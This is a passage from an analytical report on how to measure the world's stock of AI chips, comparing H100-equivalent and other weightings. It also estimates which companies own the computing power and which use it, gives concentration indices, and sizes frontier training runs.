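| Purchase price | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 45% |
| Power draw | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 54% |
| Peak 8-bit operations (H100e) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 56% |
| Estimated capacity for running agents | – | – | 1 | – | 25 | 93% |

Counting all chips equally treats them as if they did the same amount of work. This overstates the share of computing power held by companies with many small chips, such as Amazon, and misses the performance gains of newer generations.

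Weighting by price assumes that buyers pay in proportion to what a chip can do. Google and Amazon pay far less per unit of computing power than Nvidia's customers, so this method understates their computing power. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 5.9 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100, and a dollar spent on Trainium2 bought 4.4 times as much. Weighting by price also overstates the computing power of companies that bought earlier, since the average dollar spent on chips in 2025 bought 91% more performance than one spent in 2024.

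Power is the easiest weight to check from outside, because permits and substations show roughly how much electricity a site can draw. But weighting by power favours owners of older, less efficient chips. Epoch AI estimates that the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, yet a megawatt of either counts the same.

The H100e assumes that arithmetic speed limits the work, that every chip reaches the same fraction of its peak speed, and that developers use 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI considers the choice of 8 bits harmless in most cases, because a chip usually runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The GB300 is an exception because it does 8-bit arithmetic no faster than the GB200, the rack version of the B200, but 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster. The H100 gains no speed from 4-bit numbers. A measure that uses each chip's best format and adjusts for the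 length of the numbers counts a GB300 as 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own high-speed memory. Weighting chips by bandwidth assumes that they spend most of their time waiting for data. The H200 counts for more than the H100 by this measure because, as IFP explains, Nvidia built it by giving the H100 more and faster memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second and the H100 3.35. The million H200s that China could import under the January 2026 rule would count as 1 million H100e, but as 1.4 million H100s if weighted by bandwidth.

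The most direct way to weight chips is to run a real task on them and count the output. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents on a system to find how many agents it can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reported 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of about 41. The lead is about 20-fold per megawatt, because a GB300 draws about twice as much power. Such a weight holds only for the model, speed target and software used in the test.

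### The H20

Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip for China, gets a very different weight depending on whether chips are compared by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists about 963,000 H20s sold in 2024 but counts them as about 144,000 H100e, because each H20 does 15% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. The US export rules in force when Nvidia designed the chip limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth. The H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, 19% faster than the H100, and has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. By bandwidth, the same 963,000 chips were equivalent to about 1.15 million H100s, about eight times their H100e total.

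The H20's share of everything Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2024 ranges from a twentieth to more than a quarter.

| Weight | H20's share of Nvidia's sales, Q3 2024 |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations (H100e) | 5% |
| Purchase price | 14% |
| Power draw | 17% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22% to 29% |
| One per chip | 26% |

The bandwidth figure is a range because the table combines the H100 and the H200. It would be 29% if all the other chips Nvidia sold that quarter were H100s and 22% if they were all H200s.

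Whether the low figure or the high one is more useful depends on what the owner does with the chip. Running a language model has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token it must read the model and the stored conversation from memory again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both stages with a simple rule:

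time for a stage = the longer of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

That article's example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), running on a rack of 72 GB200s. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. With 100 users, arithmetic speed limits prefill, which needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and only 1 millisecond of memory traffic. Memory bandwidth limits decode, which needs about 920 milliseconds of memory traffic and at most 50 of arithmetic.

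The same rule gives the H20 a different weight for each kind of work. The times below are illustrative and assume that a chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time.

| Work | Arithmetic on an H100 | Memory traffic on an H100 | Time on an H100 | Time on an H20 | H20's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly prefill | 8 s | 1 s | 8 s | 53 s | 0.15 |
| Mixed | 4 s | 8 s | 8 s | 27 s | 0.3 |
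| Mostly decode | 1 s | 8 s | 8 s | 6.7 s | 1.2 |

The H20 outperforms the H100 only when memory traffic would take an H100 more than about 6.7 times as long as the arithmetic. Operators can arrange this by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. A Chinese company with some stronger chips for prefill could use its H20s almost entirely for decode, where each is worth slightly more than an H100.

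Training mostly resembles prefill because the model processes whole passages of text at once, so 0.15 is a reasonable weight for an H20 used in training. The main exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating those answers is inference, which chips with fast memory do comparatively well.

Epoch AI's spending series implies that Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s by the end of September 2025. These are equivalent to about 225,000 H100s for a prefill-heavy job and about 1.8 million for pure decode. Estimates of China's computing power in H100 equivalents therefore understate how many people its companies could serve with finished models more than they understate the companies' ability to train new ones.

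### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a second unit, the Inference Performance Index, meant only for inference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that it was needed because a new chip can improve inference by much more than its arithmetic speed suggests. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li compares chips for the index on their memory and the links between them as well as on operations per second.

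The index estimates how much output a chip could produce on fixed agent workloads. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and adding the results to a growing record that it must keep in memory. The workload has to be fixed because a system that serves more users at once produces more tokens in total but answers each user more slowly. The unit is one GB300. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reported that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on these workloads, so an H100 counts as about 0.04.

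Nine days later, Li applied the index to the chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold, so the average H100e in the stock had become about 1.8 times as useful for agents.

Six months earlier, Epoch AI had found almost no such gap. Its May article estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, the same as its estimate for computing power at the time, even though memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold. The results probably differ because the two models treat the links between chips differently. The May model added up the world's arithmetic and bandwidth regardless of which chips supplied them. It accounted for communication between chips only through an efficiency factor, set to match 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware, so it could not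 capture the gain from replacing eight-chip servers with 72-chip racks. Neither growth rate is a direct measurement, and the 4.6-fold figure depends heavily on the agent workloads that the index assumes.

### Why the newest chips gain most

An H100 server usually links eight chips closely enough for them to work as one. The GB200 and GB300 come in racks that link 72. Nexithon Technologies reported that a GB300 in such a rack has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although both use the same silicon.

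Large groups of chips help because every group must hold and read its own copy of the model, however many users it serves. Stored as 4-bit numbers, the trillion parameters of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 for users' conversations. A rack of GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves 20,200. By Epoch AI's figures for this model, a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so there is room for about four such conversations per H100 and about 63 per GB300.

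Reading the model also takes a fixed amount of time. At full memory speed, eight H100s need about 19 milliseconds to read the whole model once, and a GB300 rack needs 0.9. A user who expects 35 tokens a second allows 29 milliseconds for each token. Reading the model would take two-thirds of that time on the H100 server and 3% on the rack, before either processed anyone's conversation.

These figures are upper limits, because in practice the rack would reach the limit of its arithmetic speed long before it filled its memory, and operators can keep idle conversations in cheaper storage. Still, they explain how a chip with 2.5 times the 8-bit speed can have 25 times the capacity. The chip's own speed accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the larger group for about 1.9. Larger memory, 4-bit arithmetic and other differences account for the remaining factor of about five.

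The advantage shrinks for a small model that fits comfortably on one chip and grows for very large ones. Nvidia has claimed up to 15 times the output per megawatt for the GB300 over the H200 on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and a larger lead on one with 2.8 trillion. Nvidia has an interest in the comparison, but the direction of its claims fits the arithmetic above. Agents also differ in what they need from a chip. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and memory size varies widely between uses such as chatbots and agents that operate a computer, which would mean that no single weight can be right for both.

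### What the choice does to shares

The faster the stock grows in the chosen unit, the larger the share of it that is new. By the formula for steady growth, 62% of the world's computing power is less than a year old if it grows 2.6-fold a year. If the world's capacity for agents grows 4.6-fold a year, 78% of that capacity is less than a year old.

Suppose one company held 10% of the stock a year ago and has bought nothing since, while another has bought 10% of everything sold in the past year and owned nothing before. The first now holds 3.8% of the world's H100e but only 2.2% of the capacity for running agents. The second holds 6.2% and 7.8%. The second company's stock is 1.6 times the first's in H100e and 3.5 times in agent capacity. Measuring the same chips by the inference index instead of H100e therefore brings a company's share of the stock closer to its share of recent sales.

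Benchmarks don't always favour Nvidia's customers. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reported that Amazon's newest chip narrowly beat the GB300 in a test on a 744-billion-parameter model. Trainium3 also gave up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar, although the GB300 system started answering sooner. The cost figures suggest that the 4% lead is per chip. Trainium3 has only about half the GB300's peak 8-bit speed, so the H100e would give Amazon about half the credit that this test does.

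H100e can also misstate relative performance within a single generation, though by less. On the same 744-billion-parameter model family, SemiAnalysis measured 14,234 tokens a second per GB200 and 16,586 per GB300, at 135 tokens a second per user. The GB300's throughput was 17% higher, but the two chips have the same H100e value, and going by 4-bit speed, the GB300's throughput would be 50% higher.

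### Software and the rest of the system

Software improvements also change the measured output of chips already installed. The Decoder reported that Nvidia achieved a 2.7-fold gain in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, by improving only its software. In *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the software company doubleAI claimed three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, on the B200. That made its B200s faster than every comparable published GB300 result. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and doubleAI's result covers one model, but gains of this size are as large as the difference between two chip generations in H100e.

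If a stock were measured by output, a software release could enlarge it overnight, and a company with good engineers would appear to own more hardware than a rival with identical chips. Output may be the right measure of how many agents a company can run, but it is an awkward measure of hardware because it also reflects the owner's skill and the chip designer's software. It would make the stocks of AMD's customers look smaller. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that AMD's chips fell behind when operators combined several techniques for speeding up inference, and later software could narrow that gap without any new AMD chips.

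Storage also affects how many tokens a chip produces. Nexithon Technologies described a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on a server with eight B300s for eight hours at a time. When they added a shared store for earlier parts of each conversation, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour. Without it, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations.

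Even the same system's output varies with the number of requests it handles at once. In a November 2026 MLPerf result, Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, produced 48,929 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, or about 32 per user. With five requests, the same kind of system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. Mixing results from different loads could change a chip's weight 60-fold.

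Epoch AI accepts some of these problems to keep the unit simple. It calls the H100e an imperfect proxy but still considers operations per second the most useful single measure, because the chips are built for arithmetic. It continues to report its totals in H100e and uses the new index for inference. This split fits the mechanics above, since arithmetic limits most training work, while memory and links limit much of inference. But training a frontier model also depends on the network that joins thousands of chips, which the H100e leaves out as well.

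The weights will soon change again. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on agent workloads. That figure is probably the most favourable case, but even with a tenfold gain in ordinary use, a company with 100 megawatts of Rubin chips would match the agent capacity of a rival with a gigawatt of GB300s.

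## Who owns the stock and who uses it

Comparing companies requires knowing which chips each one has. Chip designers rarely name their customers, and cloud companies rarely publish what they bought or who rents it. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners mainly by dividing up Nvidia's sales. It estimates use separately, mostly from how much electricity developers use and how much they spend. The two rankings differ widely. At the end of 2025, Google owned the most AI computing power, while OpenAI, which owned almost none, probably used the most.

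### How Epoch AI divides chips among owners

Nvidia designed about two-thirds of the stock and sells to many companies, so its sales take the most work to divide among buyers. It does not list those buyers, but it often states what share of its data-centre revenue came from the largest ones. It reported about 50% from large cloud providers for the quarter to July 2025, and slightly over 50% from hyperscalers for the quarter to January 2026. These groups probably differ, since Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to include Meta as well. On that reading, adding Meta raises the July figure to about 60%, so the five companies' share of Nvidia's sales fell by several points in half a year.

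Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's percentages count the final buyer, not the server maker that takes delivery, because hyperscalers could hardly make up half of direct sales when so many chips pass through intermediaries. Nvidia uses purchase orders and product specifications to estimate where those chips end up.

Outside analysts estimated the split between the five companies. Bloomberg estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia chips each bought in 2024.

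| Buyer | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia chips bought, 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 5% | 7% to 8% |

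Bloomberg's percentages are lower than Epoch AI's partly because they are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes products such as gaming chips that hyperscalers do not buy in quantity. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so a company that accounted for 19% of total revenue accounted for about 21% of data-centre revenue.

No comparable analysts' figures were available for 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted the 2024 shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the buyers' capital spending. Meta's capital spending reached $72 billion in 2025. If Meta had still bought 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products, Nvidia's share of Meta's spending would have fallen in a year when AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. This adjustment is open to question, because a separate model based on capital spending gave 11% for Meta and 18%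 for Microsoft.

Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta. Oracle leases its buildings, so nearly all of that went to equipment, and Epoch AI therefore put its share at 7% to 8%, above the 6% that total spending alone would suggest. A share of that size implies that Oracle bought a little over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's biggest project, its campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 by September, which is a plausible portion of those purchases.

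Capital spending is much less informative about Google and Amazon, because it also covers data centres full of their own chips and, at Amazon, warehouses.

A share of revenue also has to become a share of chips. Hyperscalers pay about 5% to 10% less than smaller cloud companies, according to SemiAnalysis, so their money buys more chips than the average price implies. The correction is:

extra chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

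Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With h at 50%, the factor is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount, so Microsoft's 21% share of revenue corresponds to about 22% of the chips. Epoch AI applies this adjustment only to chips that Nvidia sells outside China, since American companies have no use for the H20 and similar chips.

The remaining chips are simpler to assign, though not always more certain:

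- Google gets all TPUs sold through 2025, and Amazon gets all of its Trainium and Inferentia chips.
- Chinese companies, as one group, get all of Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD models made for China.
- AMD's other chips follow Omdia's 2024 estimate for the MI300X, which gave Meta about 50%, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. For 2025, Epoch AI lets Meta's share range from 30% to 60%.
- xAI gets about 550,000 H100e, which Epoch AI estimated from its two Memphis data centres.

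CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, discloses more than most. It had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI estimated its fleet at about 852,000 H100e by assuming that the added capacity held the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, then adding chips that CoreWeave probably had waiting for new buildings. At typical rents, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

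Epoch AI uses "own" loosely, to mean control. Outside investors share ownership of xAI's Colossus 2, and other companies own the Abilene site where Oracle runs its chips. Epoch AI advises against using the data to value companies' assets.

### Google owns the most, Microsoft buys the most from Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned far more AI computing power than any other owner at the end of 2025. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) listed the totals for the other hyperscalers. The last column below shows each total as a share of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, adjusted slightly so that the shares add up to Epoch AI's 71%.

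| Owner | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2025 | H100e owned, end of 2025 | Share of all H100e sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9% | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 21% | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 9% | 2.5 million | 12.5% |
| Meta | 13% | 2.3 million | 11.5% |
| Oracle | 7% to 8% | just over 1 million | 5% |

Microsoft bought more than twice as much from Nvidia as Google did, but Google owned over 40% more computing power. About 3.7 million of Google's 5 million H100e come from its own TPUs, which Nvidia's accounts don't include. Amazon's in-house chips likewise put it above Meta. Network World's article says that the ranking omits Amazon's Trainium chips, but Epoch AI's data include them. The data do omit the in-house chips of Microsoft and Meta, although Epoch AI says these are far less numerous than Google's and Amazon's.

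Google's range is 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100e, so its lead over Microsoft is fairly certain. Comparing two companies that mostly buy from Nvidia needs more care. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, both companies own more, so their ranges can overlap even when one is almost certainly ahead.

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' combined share of the stock rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Their share of new chips may already have fallen below 71%. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the computing power sold, and Epoch AI assumes that the five bought about 53% of Nvidia's output. That is 35% of the world's new computing power, and Google's TPUs add another 22%. Even if the hyperscalers also took every Amazon and AMD chip, they would have received about 66% to 68% of the new computing power, depending on their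 discount. If that continued, their share of the stock would slowly decline as other buyers, such as CoreWeave, took a larger part of each quarter's sales.

Chinese companies' share of just over 5%, or about 1 million H100e, does not include smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%, a range that includes Epoch AI's other estimate of about 10%.

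### Why some pages say "over 60%"

Some accounts of the same dataset put the hyperscalers' share lower. Network World reported "more than 60%" on 10 April 2026, and a post by Epoch AI said "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The difference comes mostly from an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on 15 April. Epoch AI had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once for Oracle and once among the "Other" owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e.

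The five companies' 14.2 million H100e are 71% of a 20 million total but 68% of a 21 million total. Epoch AI's launch announcement for the dataset now gives their share as "over 70%".

The hyperscalers own around 60% of the computing power of Nvidia's chips alone, but their share of the whole stock is higher because Google and Amazon keep all of their own chips. Network World also quoted Synergy Research Group's estimate that hyperscale companies have 48% of the world's data-centre capacity, but that figure covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

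### How much the developers use

A developer's use means the computing power available to it for research, training and inference, including idle chips. Epoch AI published estimates for five American developers in September 2026. The table gives each developer's median estimate and 90% range for December 2025, and compares the median with the 16 million H100e operating at that time, assuming chips take one quarter to enter service.

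| Developer | Median H100e | 90% range | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

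The medians add up to 31% of all chips sold, or 38% to 51% of those in operation, depending on the delay. The top two developers could easily be in the opposite order. Anthropic was almost certainly behind OpenAI, even though their ranges overlap. The dataset omits Chinese developers, though Epoch AI (2026) believes the five had more computing power than any others.

The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips each year resembled those Nvidia was selling, allowing for a delay, which gives an average of about 890 H100e per megawatt. The largest uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building equipment, which Epoch AI gives a 10% chance. If it does, less of that power went to chips, and OpenAI had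 fewer of them than estimated.

Spending offers an independent check:

H100e in use = yearly spending on computing ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI spent a reported $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. After allowing for growth during the year, Epoch AI converted this to 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the power estimate. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

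The estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI had a motive to make a rival look small, so Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI also assumes that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than the Nvidia chips and TPUs in the rest of the fleet. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's computing power only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

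The spending evidence fits the memo less well. Anthropic's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power in the memo was 74% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, which Anthropic probably used. It also rented computing power elsewhere, so this range is a rough minimum for its total.

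Google DeepMind and Meta's lab do not rent most of their chips, so Epoch AI has to guess how much their parent companies give them. At Google, 69% of the 5 million H100e it owned were probably running, which gives an operating fleet of 3.4 million. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing power served its cloud business in 2025. Some of that still counts as DeepMind's, because the cloud business also sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

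DeepMind's fraction = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Multiplying this fraction by 3.4 million gives the 1.58 million in the table. The 50% comes from a company statement, though Google did not say whether it was measuring electrical power, money or computing operations. The other two percentages are informed guesses, and together they put DeepMind's share anywhere from 32% to 67%. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training and research alone at 40% of Google's computing power. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because it would leave only 10% for everything else Google does outside its cloud business, including running Gemini for consumers.

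The estimate for Meta works similarly. Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half of those to the lab. Meta uses the rest mostly to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its apps. The range for the lab is so wide because Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would support this core business, but later in the year it moved heavily towards frontier AI.

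### Where ownership and use part

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025 and rented almost all of it. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google owned the most, but about 1.6 million of its H100e were not yet running and 1.8 million served other customers and products. That left DeepMind with less than a third of what Google owned.

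The same chips can also be rented more than once. Microsoft was almost certainly the customer that brought in 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and it rents some of the capacity it gets from such companies to its own customers. The owners' data lists these chips under CoreWeave, but Microsoft pays to rent them and another company may run its work on them. Meta, one of the largest owners, has also signed contracts to rent from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

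Even "use" is ambiguous when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on other companies' clouds, so its total includes them, and they make up roughly 10% of it. OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, so its total probably excludes them. Including them could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's figure. At that upper limit, OpenAI would use about 2.2 million H100e, and the five developers together would use 41% of the operating stock instead of 38%.

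### The Colossus 1 rental

Colossus 1 in Memphis contains about 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 Blackwells, or 276,000 H100e. SpaceXAI used it until Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month.

Applied to the December 2025 estimates, the Colossus 1 transfer would have raised Anthropic's computing power from 1.19 million to 1.47 million H100e and cut SpaceXAI's from 615,000 to 340,000. Anthropic would have gone from having about twice as much as SpaceXAI to more than four times as much, while SpaceX's rank among owners would have stayed the same. In practice SpaceXAI lost a smaller fraction of its computing power, because SpaceX had expanded Colossus to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026.

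Anthropic's payment also shows that estimating use from spending can be misleading. At $2 per H100e-hour, a common rate in 2025, $1.25 billion a month would pay for about 860,000 H100e, three times the size of Colossus 1. Part of the difference is the unknown portion of Colossus 2 that the payment also covers, and the rest is probably a higher price. SpaceX later agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's payment would cover Colossus 1 and about 100,000 H100e of Colossus 2.

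Under its contract, Google, the largest owner of AI chips, rents computing power from SpaceX while renting out its own chips to Anthropic and others. Without further expansion, the two rentals would leave SpaceXAI with at most 850,000 of the 1.4 million H100e that SpaceX owned in mid-2026.

### How concentrated designers, owners and users are

Economists often summarise the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. The index is 10,000 if one company has the whole market and 1,000 if ten companies have equal shares.

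For designers at the end of 2025, the calculation uses 67% for Nvidia and 18% for Google. The remaining 15% belongs to Amazon, AMD and Huawei, here at 6%, 6% and 3%, their approximate shares three months earlier:

67² + 18² + 6² + 6² + 3² = 4,894

Nvidia's share accounts for more than nine-tenths of the index, so errors in the smaller designers' shares barely change it. If designers outside the dataset supplied 10% of all computing power, every share would fall by a tenth and the index would drop to about 4,000.

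For owners, the five hyperscalers' shares of 25%, 17%, 12.5%, 11.5% and 5% contribute 1,228 points to the index. CoreWeave, at 4.3%, and xAI, at 2.8%, add 26. Epoch AI does not know who owns most of the remaining 22%, but it believes CoreWeave is the sixth-largest owner. The index is therefore about 1,250 if the other owners are all tiny and about 1,350 if they are all as large as CoreWeave. The uncertainty in Google's share matters more, since the top of its estimated range would add a little over 200 points.

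The five developers' shares of the operating stock contribute 325 to the index for users. Other users, whose sizes are mostly unknown, used the remaining 62%. If none of them used more than OpenAI did, the index was between 325 and about 970.

| What is shared out, end of 2025 | Concentration index |
|---|---|
| Designers, by spending on chips in the last quarter | over 6,400 |
| Designers, by computing power sold in the last quarter | 4,800 to 4,900 |
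| Designers, by all computing power sold | 4,900 |
| Owners, by all computing power sold | 1,250 to 1,350 |
| Users, by operating computing power | 325 to 970 |

Concentration among chip designers is almost the same whether it is measured by one quarter's sales or the accumulated stock, but it is more than 1,500 points higher when measured in money instead of computing power. Concentration drops most between designers and owners. Nvidia's chips are spread across many buyers, and Google is the only company with a large share of both design and ownership.

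### Growth in late 2026

The developers' shares of use are probably rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend about $50 billion in 2026.

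If OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power grew as fast as their spending in 2026, and the world's operating stock grew 2.6-fold, OpenAI's share would rise from 11% to about 13% and Anthropic's from 7% to about 11%. The assumption that computing power grows as fast as spending is rough. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its spending in 2025 because chips became cheaper and better, but rents rose in 2026, and Anthropic probably paid well above the usual price for Colossus.

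Some of Anthropic's recent growth may not last, because it depends on short contracts. Its amended filing for a stock-market listing included $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Epoch AI's total includes that $5 billion, short-term computing was about half of the quarter's spending. The cost turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss in the third. Revenue rose to $17 billion but grew more slowly than before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Computing and infrastructure therefore cost nearly 60% of revenue, which limits how long spending can grow faster than sales without outside money. The filing also listed $895.4 billion of computing commitments, more than 20 years of spending at the third-quarter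 rate, so Anthropic has committed to a much larger fleet.

Anthropic is also becoming an owner. Broadcom reported $21 billion of TPU orders from the company in late 2025 and early 2026 and planned to supply about 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to roughly 600,000 TPUv7s, or 1.4 million H100e, which is more computing power than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. If the TPUs arrive on schedule, Anthropic will own more computing power than Oracle did at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cites Anthropic's building programme as evidence that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to slow the largest developers.

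## What the stock decides about frontier training

A developer trains a model on the chips it can use at the time, whatever year they were sold, so the installed stock seems a better guide than yearly sales to who can train frontier models. The size of training runs supports this only in part, because even the largest known runs need a small fraction of the world's chips.

### What one run needs

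The size of a training run, in arithmetic operations, is the product of four quantities:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 35% utilisation, a 90-day run of that size needs:

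5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 184,000 H100s

184,000 H100s are 0.9% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 1.1% of the 16 million that were probably running. xAI trained the model when the stock was smaller, and the same number of chips was 2.7% of all the H100e sold by the end of 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI had 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 in March 2025, so the number is plausible.

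The result depends heavily on utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At 15%, the Grok 4 run would need 429,000 H100s. If half of its operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, it would need 413,000. Training in 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, would cut the requirement by up to half. A fair range for the run is therefore about 0.5% to 3% of the operating stock.

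Renting 184,000 H100s for 90 days would cost between $600 million and $1.2 billion at Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Buying them at about $28,200 each would cost $5.2 billion. The purchase costs more because the chips can work for years after the run ends. Sales figures include the $5.2 billion once, in the quarter of delivery, and do not reflect later runs on the same chips.

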